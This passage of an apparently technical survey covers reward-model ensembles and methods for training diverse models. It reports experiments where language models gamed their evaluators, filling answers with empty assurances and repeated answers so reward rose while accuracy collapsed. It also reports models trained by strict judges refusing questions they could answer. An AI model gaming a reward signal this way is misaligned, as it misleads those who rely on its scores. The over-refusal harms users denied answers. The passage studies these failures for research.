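The proof assumes that errors average zero and are independent from one response to the next, which rules out a shared error. Some of the experiments build in the same assumption. In these, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for each text, and Banerjee and colleagues defined the true reward as the middle of that range. If the model had overrated every flowery text, the inflated scores would have counted as the true reward.

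### Panels of different language models

A panel of judges from different companies should be more varied than five copies of T5, because the judges differ in training data and design as well as random seed. Recent experiments with such panels again found that they helped but did not prevent all failures.

Afrin and Shihab tested selection without any training, in the audit of 120 mathematics problems described earlier. Compared with the average single judge, using all five judges together raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeded its true value (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The ensemble reduced inflated scores more clearly than it improved the answers.

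The choice of combining rule mattered less. The audit also tested two more complex rules. One weights judges by how their errors vary together, and the other, CARE, is designed to remove hidden influences common to all the judges. They picked a correct answer for 13 and 11 problems respectively, again not clearly different from the plain mean. Only the error-weighted rule overrated the answers it picked no more than the mean did. For 44 problems, at least one of the 32 candidate answers was correct, so every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of the problems that had one.

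One reason may be that the judges had little independent information to combine. In a related audit by Afrin and Shihab, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of roughly 0.56 between their errors. This estimate may exaggerate the overlap, because they measured errors against another learned judge, whose own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel.

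Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit in reinforcement learning on medical questions. Training on the average rating of two judges gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, compared with 0.296 and 0.338 for training on each judge alone. Discarding answers on which the judges strongly disagreed raised the score to 0.347. The best version used a different pair, gave more weight to the more confident judge and discarded disputed answers. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best of five single judges. One of its two judges also marked the test, but the method still came first when an unrelated model marked it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain over the best single judge was small and not statistically significant. The researchers note that their method adds little when the judges mostly agree.

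Longer training can undo the benefit of a panel. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, without giving it the correct answers. They gave an evaluator each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?" and used the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes" as the reward. When the model evaluated its own solutions, accuracy rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, almost exactly as it did when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

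When training continued well past that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Solutions filled with empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", or repeated the final answer many times. The researchers attribute this to acquiescence bias, a tendency to agree with whatever one is asked about.

They then added three evaluators from other developers, Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral-Nemo, and averaged the four rewards. Because the rewards were logarithms, one evaluator's low probability could reduce the average considerably. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the reward is the same as if all four had given it 0.29. An empty phrase therefore needed a high probability from almost all the evaluators to earn a high reward. The reward curve became smoother, but the collapse still happened. The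 model had found templates that led most of the evaluators to give "Yes" a high probability for wrong solutions. Rentschler and Roberts did not test the minimum or a disagreement penalty, although neither would lower the score of a phrase that received the same high probability from all four evaluators.

### When the panel shares a doubt

Judges can also share a tendency to reject good answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and an admission of ignorance 0.5. Lenient judges accepted many wrong answers, and models trained with those judges never learned to decline. Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter. In the strictest case, the judges accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained model's answers.

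At that level the judges rejected many correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. The training questions included twelve such capitals that the language model could already name. A majority vote of five judges rejected ten of the twelve for one model and eleven for the other. After training, the models refused to name 85 and 95 per cent of the former capitals they could previously name, on questions not used in training. Single judges at the same strictness did similar damage. Voting could not prevent this because the judges tended to reject the same correct answers. When one of four judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76 to 88 per cent of cases.

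Strictness explains part of the loss. The two models lost 19 and 50 per cent of the former capitals when correct answers were rejected at random, often enough to produce as many refusals overall. To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, Yue and Vance copied one judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. Llama refused 31 per cent of the unseen former capitals when all twelve verdicts were "accept" and 97 per cent when all were "reject". Qwen refused 15 and 76 per cent.

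Training also made the judges' bias more extreme. One judge rejected 84 per cent of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46 per cent of those about present-day ones. The model trained with that judge refused to answer 89 per cent of questions about the capitals of former states and only 5 per cent of those about present-day capitals, so whether it answered depended almost entirely on whether the state still existed.

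The experiments cover only short factual questions. The researchers also did not train a model with a more lenient panel, which would have rejected just two and four of the twelve answers and so might have done much less harm.

### Which measurements moved

The accuracy of reward models on held-out examples did not predict the failures that appeared in training. Among T5 models of the same size trained for the same task, accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, and the held-out examples contained few of the list-filled or overlong outputs that training later produced. Accuracy can also improve while the shared error remains. The five-judge panel in the study by Yue and Vance separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of its members, but it still passed on the same blind spot.

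The spread of an ensemble's scores can help reveal when an optimiser is exploiting one of its members. During reinforcement learning against a single reward model, Eisenstein and colleagues regularly used pairs of reward models to rank five summaries of the same post. The rankings agreed less and less as training went on, especially when the drift penalty was weak and the two models had been pretrained separately. Disagreement is harder to interpret once it is part of the reward. Coste and colleagues penalised variance, which trained the optimiser to keep disagreement low. A small spread at the end of such a run could mean that the outputs are good or that the optimiser has found errors the members share.

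Simple counts of the outputs' contents were more informative. The share of lists and the length of Reddit summaries moved far outside the range of the human comparisons, and numbers quickly disappeared from the news summaries. Liu and colleagues saw a similar drift when they used four judges one at a time. The average answer had 1,610 characters before training and between 3,016 and 4,742 afterwards, depending on the judge. With one of the judges, adding a length penalty to training brought the average down to 1,815 characters without lowering the test score. When several judges used separately push outputs in the same direction, combining them is unlikely to cancel the effect.

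An evaluator can miss the failure if it learned from the same data as the ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated their evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the human comparisons. Ensembles still beat single reward models, but the new evaluation showed more cases in which further reinforcement learning made the outputs worse. The earlier T5 evaluator probably shared some of the ensemble's errors. In the mathematics experiment, the collapse was plain because Rentschler and Roberts could compare every answer with the correct one.

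Overall totals can hide a loss confined to one kind of case. Out of every 100 new questions, models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, against 26.6 for models trained with equally frequent random rejections. Yue and Vance found the loss only when they counted refusals separately for each kind of question. The models had not forgotten the answers. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", models trained by single strict judges gave the right capital for 90 to 95 per cent of the former states they had refused to answer about.

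## Choosing what makes the members differ

An ensemble can reveal an error only if at least one member avoids it. The designer therefore has to choose what differs between members, such as their random seeds, their training data, the models they start from or the people who label their examples. Varying only what is easiest to vary leaves most causes of shared error in place, including the training process itself.

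### Why separate training runs find the same rule

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images with a handwritten digit above a small colour photograph. In one class, the digit is always 0 and the photograph shows a car. In the other, the digit is always 1 and the photograph shows a truck. A network can learn to classify the images by the digit, the vehicle, or both.

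The researchers trained networks of four standard designs on 50,000 of these images, and all four learned to separate the classes perfectly. Shuffling the photographs among the test images, so that a 0 might sit above a truck, did not reduce the networks' accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. One of the designs classified 95.4 per cent of the photographs correctly when it trained on photographs alone, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) extended the test to all ten digits and ten kinds of photograph, and the network again relied mainly on the digit.

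Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. In a second set of experiments, on artificial data, Shah and colleagues measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. Given one simple feature and 249 complex ones, a network used only the simple one, even when the simple feature was right 95 per cent of the time and the complex ones were always right.

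The researchers trained several networks from different seeds on data where the simple feature could give at most 75 per cent accuracy. A single network scored about 75 per cent, and so did ensembles of three, five and ten, because the members all misclassified the same cases. On data where every feature was equally simple, different seeds led to different features, and ensembles of five and ten improved accuracy by about 15 and 20 per cent. A new seed can therefore change which of several equally simple features a network learns, but it does not change the preference for simple features.

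Better starting weights helped only partly. Shah and colleagues took a network that already used complex features and blended its weights with random ones. When the blend was at least half random, further training produced a network that used only the simple feature. Even the unblended network began to use the simple feature alongside the complex ones.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that "feature" has no general definition, so researchers had shown simplicity bias on artificial datasets like these, with images assembled from parts they could name. Natural data may not produce such complete reliance on one feature.

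Training has other tendencies that a new seed does not remove. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Contamination* that a small network trained from random weights can learn background features along with the useful ones, even when the background has no relation to the label. The network then fails when the background changes. A designer who searched the training data for spurious correlations would not find this problem.

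Shared pretraining narrows the options further, since members fine-tuned from one base model start with the same learned features. Shared labels can also be consistently wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an earlier team that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and got a model that copied each article's opening sentences. The team attributed this to labellers who were short of time and favoured copies because they could quickly be sure those were accurate. Every member of an ensemble trained on those comparisons would have learned from labels with the same bias.

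### What a designer can vary

The table lists seven sources of variation, roughly in order of what it costs to build a new member.

| What differs | Errors it can break | Errors it leaves shared | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of one fine-tuning run | Those from the base model, the labels and simplicity bias | One fine-tuning run per member |
| Resampled data | Those that depend on a few examples | Those from any spurious feature found throughout the data | The same, with fewer examples per member |
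| Adapters or small output heads on one base model | Accidents in how one head uses the base model's features | Those from anything the base model fails to represent | Little, since the members share most of their computation |
| Pretraining seed | Accidents in what one base model learned | Those from the pretraining text, the labels and simplicity bias | One pretraining run per member |
| Architecture | Those peculiar to one network design | Those from the data, the labels and biases common to many designs | A pretraining run and more engineering |
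| Model family | Those peculiar to one developer's data and methods | Those common to all developers | Very high to build, but modest if a suitable model already exists |
| Labellers or kinds of evidence | Those in one set of labels or one kind of input | Those that the new source also contains | Human time or new measurements |

### Members built on one base model

Gleave and Irving tested the first two sources of variation together. They fine-tuned reward models from one base model, gave each a different random final layer, and resampled the data so that each member trained on a random half of the comparisons, with each comparison counted twice. They then used disagreement among the members to decide which of the remaining comparisons to label. After 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

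To find out why, they needed data with known answers, so they trained a model on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels drawn from those predictions. The rank correlation between the members' disagreement and the ensemble's error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42. Even the best ensemble's disagreement explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in its error. Resampling the data made no significant difference.

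These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and the only task was judging summaries. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they came from one base model. Later experiments on separately pretrained reward models, described in the previous section, support this.

Resampling the training data changes some predictions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) report in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that about 10 per cent of predictions flipped when they fine-tuned language models on one random half of a dataset instead of the other. But resampling doesn't remove a pattern that holds throughout the dataset, such as the pairing of each 0 with a car in the digit-and-photograph data.

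Small output heads reduce the compute needed for a large ensemble. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) runs each answer once through a frozen language model, passes the resulting list of numbers to several heads, each a small network that outputs a score, and uses the standard deviation of the scores to measure uncertainty. The heads can differ in how they use those numbers but, like the final layers in Khosravani's method, they cannot recover anything the frozen model has lost.

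A related design puts the variety inside one model. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copied some layers of a language model eight times, trained the copies to specialise, and merged them into a single reward model. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the versions that used more of the specialised copies generally gave better results than ensembles of four seeds, and the merged model needed no more compute to run than an ordinary one. However, the larger reward model that judged the results was trained on the same preference data, so it could not reliably expose errors in the labels. The scores it gave also fell after an early peak, which suggests that some exploitable errors remained.

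### Separate pretraining and different architectures

Members that are pretrained separately each learn their own features. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models instead of one large one, which would limit the cost but might make each member less accurate. The Google experiments showed that separately pretrained members still share tendencies when they learn from the same human comparisons.

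A change of architecture can leave the shared rule intact, as the four designs that all read the digit show. For language models, Goel and colleagues compared a Transformer, the usual design, with Mamba, which processes text differently. Their measure of similarity is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were independent. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions would agree on 82 per cent by chance, because both would be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more often than they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

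The researchers compared Falcon models of both designs with Transformers from two other families, Llama and Mistral. The instruction-tuned versions have had further training to follow requests.

| Pair of models | κ, base versions | κ, instruction-tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon Transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and Llama or Mistral | 0.01–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| Falcon Transformer and Llama or Mistral | 0.02–0.04 | 0.16–0.17 |

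Goel and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. The base models are consistent with this, since the two Falcon models resemble each other more than either resembles a model from another family. But replacing the Falcon Transformer with Falcon Mamba cut the similarity to Llama and Mistral by more than half in every comparison, so architecture may matter more than they suggest. One Mamba model is too few to settle the question. Instruction tuning made every pair more alike.

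### Different model families

Models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards that two models had both answered wrongly. On the first leaderboard, which covered 71 models, the two gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, which had 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

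In a regression on the first leaderboard, agreement was only 2.2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, but 13.5 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the second leaderboard the effects were closer, at 6.6 points for a shared developer and 5.0 for accuracy. Models from different companies may also share an origin. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

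Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, a task closer to what reward models do. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the differences from human ratings correlated at about 0.65. If all pairs were that similar, an unlimited number of such models would be worth about 1.5 independent ones. Mistakes in the human ratings may have inflated this correlation.

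The overlap seems to grow as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each band. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the rise. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on about 12,000 questions and found 160 that none of them answered correctly. All 37 models chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 models did so on each of six others.

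*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlap among newer models. The study gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the overlap, because each of those questions counts as full agreement. The answers of Claude Opus 4.5 were also closer to those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, from another company, than to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that closeness follows from accuracy, since two models that are usually right must usually agree.

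Changing the family can still help. The leaderboard pairs gave different wrong answers in 40 to 58 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. A later section gives the reduction in false agreement from pairing families.

The members should also differ from the system whose outputs they score. Goel and colleagues found that language models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41 per cent against 51 per cent).

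### Different labellers and different evidence

Some errors persist across model families because no model has the information it needs. Two of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian test concerned a government resolution that the prompt did not include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data. Adding a sixteenth model with the same inputs would probably not help, but adding one that could look up the documents might.

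Giving members different evidence can make them disagree. If a designer crops the digits out of the digit-and-photograph data, a network has to learn the vehicles, and it will then disagree with the networks that read the digits when a 0 appears above a truck. The robot with two terrain sensors avoided lava for a similar reason. But a designer who crops the input must know, or guess, which part to remove.

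New labellers can keep members from sharing errors that come from the old labels, such as the preference for copied sentences. They would have to work under different conditions, since a second group under the same time pressure might take the same shortcut. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the experiments above trained members on labels from separate groups of people. Collecting labels also takes time, and Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, take more than four years of full-time work.

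### When a more varied member makes the ensemble worse

It might seem that a designer should always add the most unusual member available. But a member can be unusual because it is often wrong. Suppose the first member's errors have variance 1, and a second member's errors have a standard deviation k times as large and a correlation ρ with the first's. The error of their mean score then has variance

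(1 + k² + 2ρk)/4.

Adding a second member that is as accurate as the first, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first's, lowers the error variance of the mean from 1 to 0.80. Adding one whose errors are independent but twice as large raises it to 1.25, so the designer would do better to leave it out. An uncorrelated second member improves the mean only if its errors are less than about 1.73 times as large as the first's.

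Unequal weights can solve this problem. Giving the independent but less accurate member a weight of 20 per cent lowers the variance to 0.80, the same as with the accurate but correlated member. However, the designer needs examples with known answers to work out how much weight to give each member.

In the Colombian test, all 15 models had an equal vote, although their accuracy ranged from 0.577 to 0.905. The majority answer scored 0.843, below each of the four best models, even though at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute the majority's lower score to the models' shared errors. The 11 weaker models, none of which scored above 0.803, probably contributed too, since they could outvote the four best. The comparison somewhat favours the best single model, because the researchers needed the answer key to identify it.

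Weak members also make unanimity rare. The 15 models were all right on 95 of the 305 questions and all wrong on 5. A system that acted only when all 15 agreed would therefore refer at least two thirds of the questions to a person, including many that the best model answered correctly.

A less accurate member can still be useful for raising an alarm. On ordinary test images, the digit readers are always right, while a network given only the photographs is wrong about 5 per cent of the time. Averaging its answers with theirs could only lower accuracy on those images. But it is the only member that would disagree when a 0 appears above a truck, and treating its disagreement as an alarm would produce a false alarm on about one ordinary image in 20.

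## Training hypotheses to disagree on unlabelled data

A designer can remove a spurious feature from a member's inputs only if they know what it is. Diversification methods try to find a member that avoids the feature even when the designer can't identify it. They train several models to fit the same labels but give different answers on unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to collect.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier for cows and camels. Every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand, so a rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both fit the labels. The unlabelled photographs include some cows in deserts. If training penalises two models for giving the same answers on these photographs, one can end up classifying by animal and the other by background. The designer then labels one photograph of a cow in a desert to find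 out which model to keep.

The unlabelled data determine which features the models can separate. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview with a researcher at Aligned AI, Armstrong describes labelled images of two zeros, one above the other, and of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so the images contain hundreds of usable features. Unlabelled images of a zero above a one separate the top digit from the bottom one. Images that combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another would separate different features.

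### DivDis: several heads on one network

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate". It trains one network that splits at the end into several heads, each of which classifies the input. Most of their experiments use two. Each training step takes some labelled and some unlabelled inputs and reduces the sum

Σ label loss(f_i) + λ₁ Σ MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ balance loss(f_i),

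where f_i is head i, and the designer chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

The label loss is the usual penalty for wrong answers on the labelled data, and it keeps every head consistent with them. MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled data, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

MI(f_i, f_j) = KL( p(y_i, y_j) ‖ p(y_i) p(y_j) ).

The formula compares how often each pair of answers occurs with how often it would occur if the heads were statistically independent. It gives zero when they are independent.

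A head could also reach zero by giving every unlabelled input the same label, since a constant answer carries no information about the other heads' answers. The balance loss discourages this by growing as the head's mix of labels on the unlabelled data moves away from the mix the designer expects, which is often the mix in the labelled data.

To choose a head, DivDis ranks the unlabelled inputs by how far apart the heads' predictions are. The designer labels the few inputs at the top of the list and keeps the head that gets most of them right. A designer can also label a random sample, which needs more labels because the heads agree on many of the inputs. Lee and colleagues prove that

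m = 2 log(2N/δ) / Δ²

random labels are enough to pick the best of N heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap between the error rates of the best head and the second best. For two heads and a 5 per cent risk of choosing wrongly, that means 36 labels if the gap is 50 percentage points and 141 if it is 25.

Sometimes the designer can choose between heads without new labels. Heat maps can show which part of an image each head relies on, and a person who knows which part should matter can pick the head that uses it.

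### Why independent answers and not opposite ones

Lee and colleagues argue against the seemingly simpler method of rewarding the heads for giving opposite answers, because a head can do this without learning a new feature. Suppose the first head classifies backgrounds, and the second does the same on the labelled photographs but reverses its answer on the unlabelled ones. The two heads disagree on every unlabelled photograph, yet both rely on the background.

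Mutual information penalises this reversal as much as full agreement, because in both cases one head's answer completely determines the other's. If each head outputs "cow" for half the photographs, the mutual information is 1 bit when they always agree, 1 bit when they always disagree, and zero when they agree on a random half. Independence doesn't guarantee a useful second feature, because a head could also achieve it by reversing its answers on an arbitrary half of the unlabelled photographs.

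### D-BAT: one disagreeing model at a time

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, do ask for opposite answers. Their method, D-BAT, trains a first model h₁ in the ordinary way. It then trains a second model, h₂, to fit the labels while also reducing, for each unlabelled input, the penalty

−α log[ p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) ].

Here p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. If both give class 1 a probability of 0.9, that chance is 0.18, and the penalty is 1.71 for α = 1. If h₂'s probability for class 1 falls to 0.1, the chance rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

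D-BAT trains its two models one at a time because the researchers found that training them together was unstable. Each model is a complete network, so a large ensemble takes more compute than it does with DivDis. But D-BAT can calculate its penalty separately for each input, whereas DivDis needs a batch large enough to estimate how often each pair of answers occurs.

The reasoning behind D-BAT resembles the unanimity guarantee. If the true rule is consistent with the labels, h₁'s error rate on the unlabelled inputs is at most the rate at which it disagrees with the consistent rule that differs from it most. D-BAT searches for that rule. If that rule disagrees with h₁ on 30 per cent of the inputs, h₁ is wrong on at most 30 per cent. But training only approximates the most different rule, so the bound it gives can be too low.

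Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that their method has the weakness Lee and colleagues describe. It fails when h₂ can distinguish labelled from unlabelled inputs more easily than it can learn another feature. This could happen if the labelled and unlabelled photographs came from different cameras.

### The square example

A small example shows how the two methods differ. The inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a square from −1 to 1 on each axis. Labelled points fill only the top-left quarter, where all are class 0, and the bottom-right quarter, where all are class 1. The true boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0, with class 1 to its right.

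A horizontal boundary with class 1 below it fits the labels just as well. So does every tilted line through the centre that passes through the two empty quarters. In the top-right quarter, the vertical boundary puts every point in class 1 and the horizontal one puts them all in class 0. In the bottom-left quarter, it is the other way round.

Suppose the first model has learned the horizontal boundary. The table compares two candidates for the second model, for two choices of unlabelled points.

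| Unlabelled points | Second boundary | Disagreement with the first | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the two empty quarters | Diagonal | 50% | 0 bits |
| In the two empty quarters | Vertical | 100% | 1 bit |
| In all four quarters | Diagonal | 25% | 0.19 bits |
| In all four quarters | Vertical | 50% | 0 bits |

D-BAT maximises disagreement between hypotheses on the unlabelled data, while DivDis minimises their mutual information. When the unlabelled points lie only in the empty quarters, D-BAT finds the true boundary and DivDis finds the diagonal. When they cover the whole square, DivDis finds the true boundary, but D-BAT's second boundary turns past the vertical and ends as the exact reverse of the first, which gets every labelled point wrong. This happens because half the unlabelled points lie where the labels already determine the answer, and D-BAT's penalty rewards disagreement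 there too. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) derive these results in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, for D-BAT and for a version of DivDis that trains its heads one at a time. A small enough α would prevent the reversal by giving the labels more weight, and Pagliardini and colleagues prefer smaller values when the unlabelled data resemble the labelled data.

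Pagliardini and colleagues use the square to argue that mutual information is the wrong measure of diversity. But they put unlabelled points only in the two empty quarters, whereas Lee and colleagues used all four. The example therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that each penalty suits a different mixture of unlabelled data. The next section describes how much accuracy the methods lose on images when the mixture is wrong.

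Lee and colleagues also trained DivDis on the square. Its two heads learned similar boundaries for roughly the first 100 steps, then moved apart, one towards the vertical and the other towards the horizontal. With 20 heads, the boundaries spread across the whole range of lines that fit the labels. DivDis also recovered the vertical boundary when the researchers blurred the points along x₁, which made the true rule fit the labels slightly worse than the spurious one.

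### Making models sensitive to different parts of the input

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, diversify models without any unlabelled data. They compare the models' input gradients, which record how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. For each pair of models and each labelled input x, they add a penalty proportional to

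∇f_i(x) · ∇f_j(x).

This product is large when both models respond in the same way to the same parts of the input. Close to a labelled input x₀, a model's output is approximately

f_i(x) ≈ f_i(x₀) + (x − x₀) · ∇f_i(x₀).

The labels force all the models to agree on the first term. If their gradients differ, their answers diverge as the input moves away from x₀.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. In training, each picture predicts the label perfectly. Each test keeps one picture informative and randomises the other three, so a model that ignores the informative picture scores about 50 per cent. The table gives the accuracy of the best member on each test. The DivDis figures come from Lee and colleagues.

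| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 models with different seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| Gradient penalty, 8 models | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| Gradient penalty, 96 models | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Trained with only that picture informative | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit alone. The gradient penalty produced models that used each of the other pictures, though the best results required dozens of models. DivDis did fairly well with four heads, but it also used unlabelled collages in which the pictures were no longer correlated.

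*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) explains why the gradient method needs so many models. An image can change in a vast number of ways, most of which never occur in natural images. Two models can therefore have very different gradients and still give the same answer to every natural image. When the researchers required only that the gradients point in unrelated directions, many models depended on one or a few pixels.

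They dealt with this by using unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, and penalising gradients that pointed in other directions. Eight models then reached 96.5, 85.1, 61.1 and 62.1 per cent on the four tests. Training each model further on the parts of the image it already used most raised these figures to 99.7, 90.9, 81.4 and 67.4, close to the maximum. The improvement again required unlabelled data, which in this experiment included the test images without their labels.

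The original gradient penalty may also scale poorly. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height of the collages, their implementation of the penalty found only the digit, with either 8 or 16 models. DivDis performed about as well as it had on the smaller collages.

### Results on spurious features

The clearest test of DivDis uses Waterbirds, a set of images of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto photographs of water or land. In the original training set, the background matches the bird in 95 per cent of the images. Lee and colleagues removed the rest, so that the background predicted the label perfectly. They took their unlabelled images from the original validation set, in which half the birds of each kind appear on the wrong background.

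They measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the model handles worst. A model that always follows the background does well on average over images where the bird and background match, but badly on this measure. Every method in the table used two heads or models.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
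| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with new labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The third row shows that new labels help little when no member has learned the right feature. DivDis used 16 labels to choose its head. In a separate comparison, it did better with four labels than two other methods with 128, although those methods used the labels to train a model, not just to choose one. Leaving out the balance loss lowered DivDis's worst-group accuracy to 77.5 per cent.

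Lee and colleagues found a similar gain for text. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In the modified training data, words such as "never" and "nobody" appeared only in contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 22.8 per cent for an ordinary model and 71.5 per cent for DivDis.

On the digit-and-photograph data, DivDis classified over 75 per cent of the photographs correctly when they were no longer paired with the digits as in training, while earlier methods did no better than chance, at 50 per cent. Heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. One label was enough to choose the better head if the designer picked an image on which the heads disagreed, and 32 were enough for images picked at random. DivDis's accuracy was still well below the 95.4 per cent that Shah and colleagues got from a network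 trained on photographs alone.

The researchers designed all these datasets around a spurious feature they already knew. The chest X-rays with drains are a more natural case. For patients without a drain, DivDis improved how well the classifier ranked sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.717 to 0.737 on a standard measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The improvement was small, and the researchers had balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing that drains matter.

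The methods also did well at detecting tumours in tissue samples from a new hospital, a task with no deliberately added spurious feature. DivDis reached 90.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 86.7 for the best of five other methods that used unlabelled data. D-BAT raised accuracy from 80.3 to 93.1 per cent in separate experiments, but it did not clearly improve single models on Office-Home, a set of pictures of everyday objects.

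### Concept extrapolation in CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to an agent that has to learn a goal in *CoinRun*, a platform game with one coin per level. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, and the agent earned a reward only for collecting it. "Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" therefore fitted the reward equally well.

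The researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. It often collected the coin, but only because the coin was in its path. In one level the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin just behind it.

Their alternative used ACE, the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation. An agent moved mostly rightwards through 50 levels with randomly placed coins and stored the images from its first 50 steps in each level. It received no reward information. ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

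The researchers used the two candidate reward functions in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards. For another agent, a person looked at two images, each showing a situation that one candidate scored highly, and chose the one that showed the intended goal. That agent then trained for 100,000 more steps in the new levels, using the corresponding reward function.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
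|---|---|
| Random moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

The last agent also went back for coins it had passed, which suggests it was pursuing the coin itself. Leask and colleagues made a similar choice with their rebuilt tank detector. They compared the two photographs on which the old and new classifiers differed most, and these clearly showed which classifier had learned about tanks.

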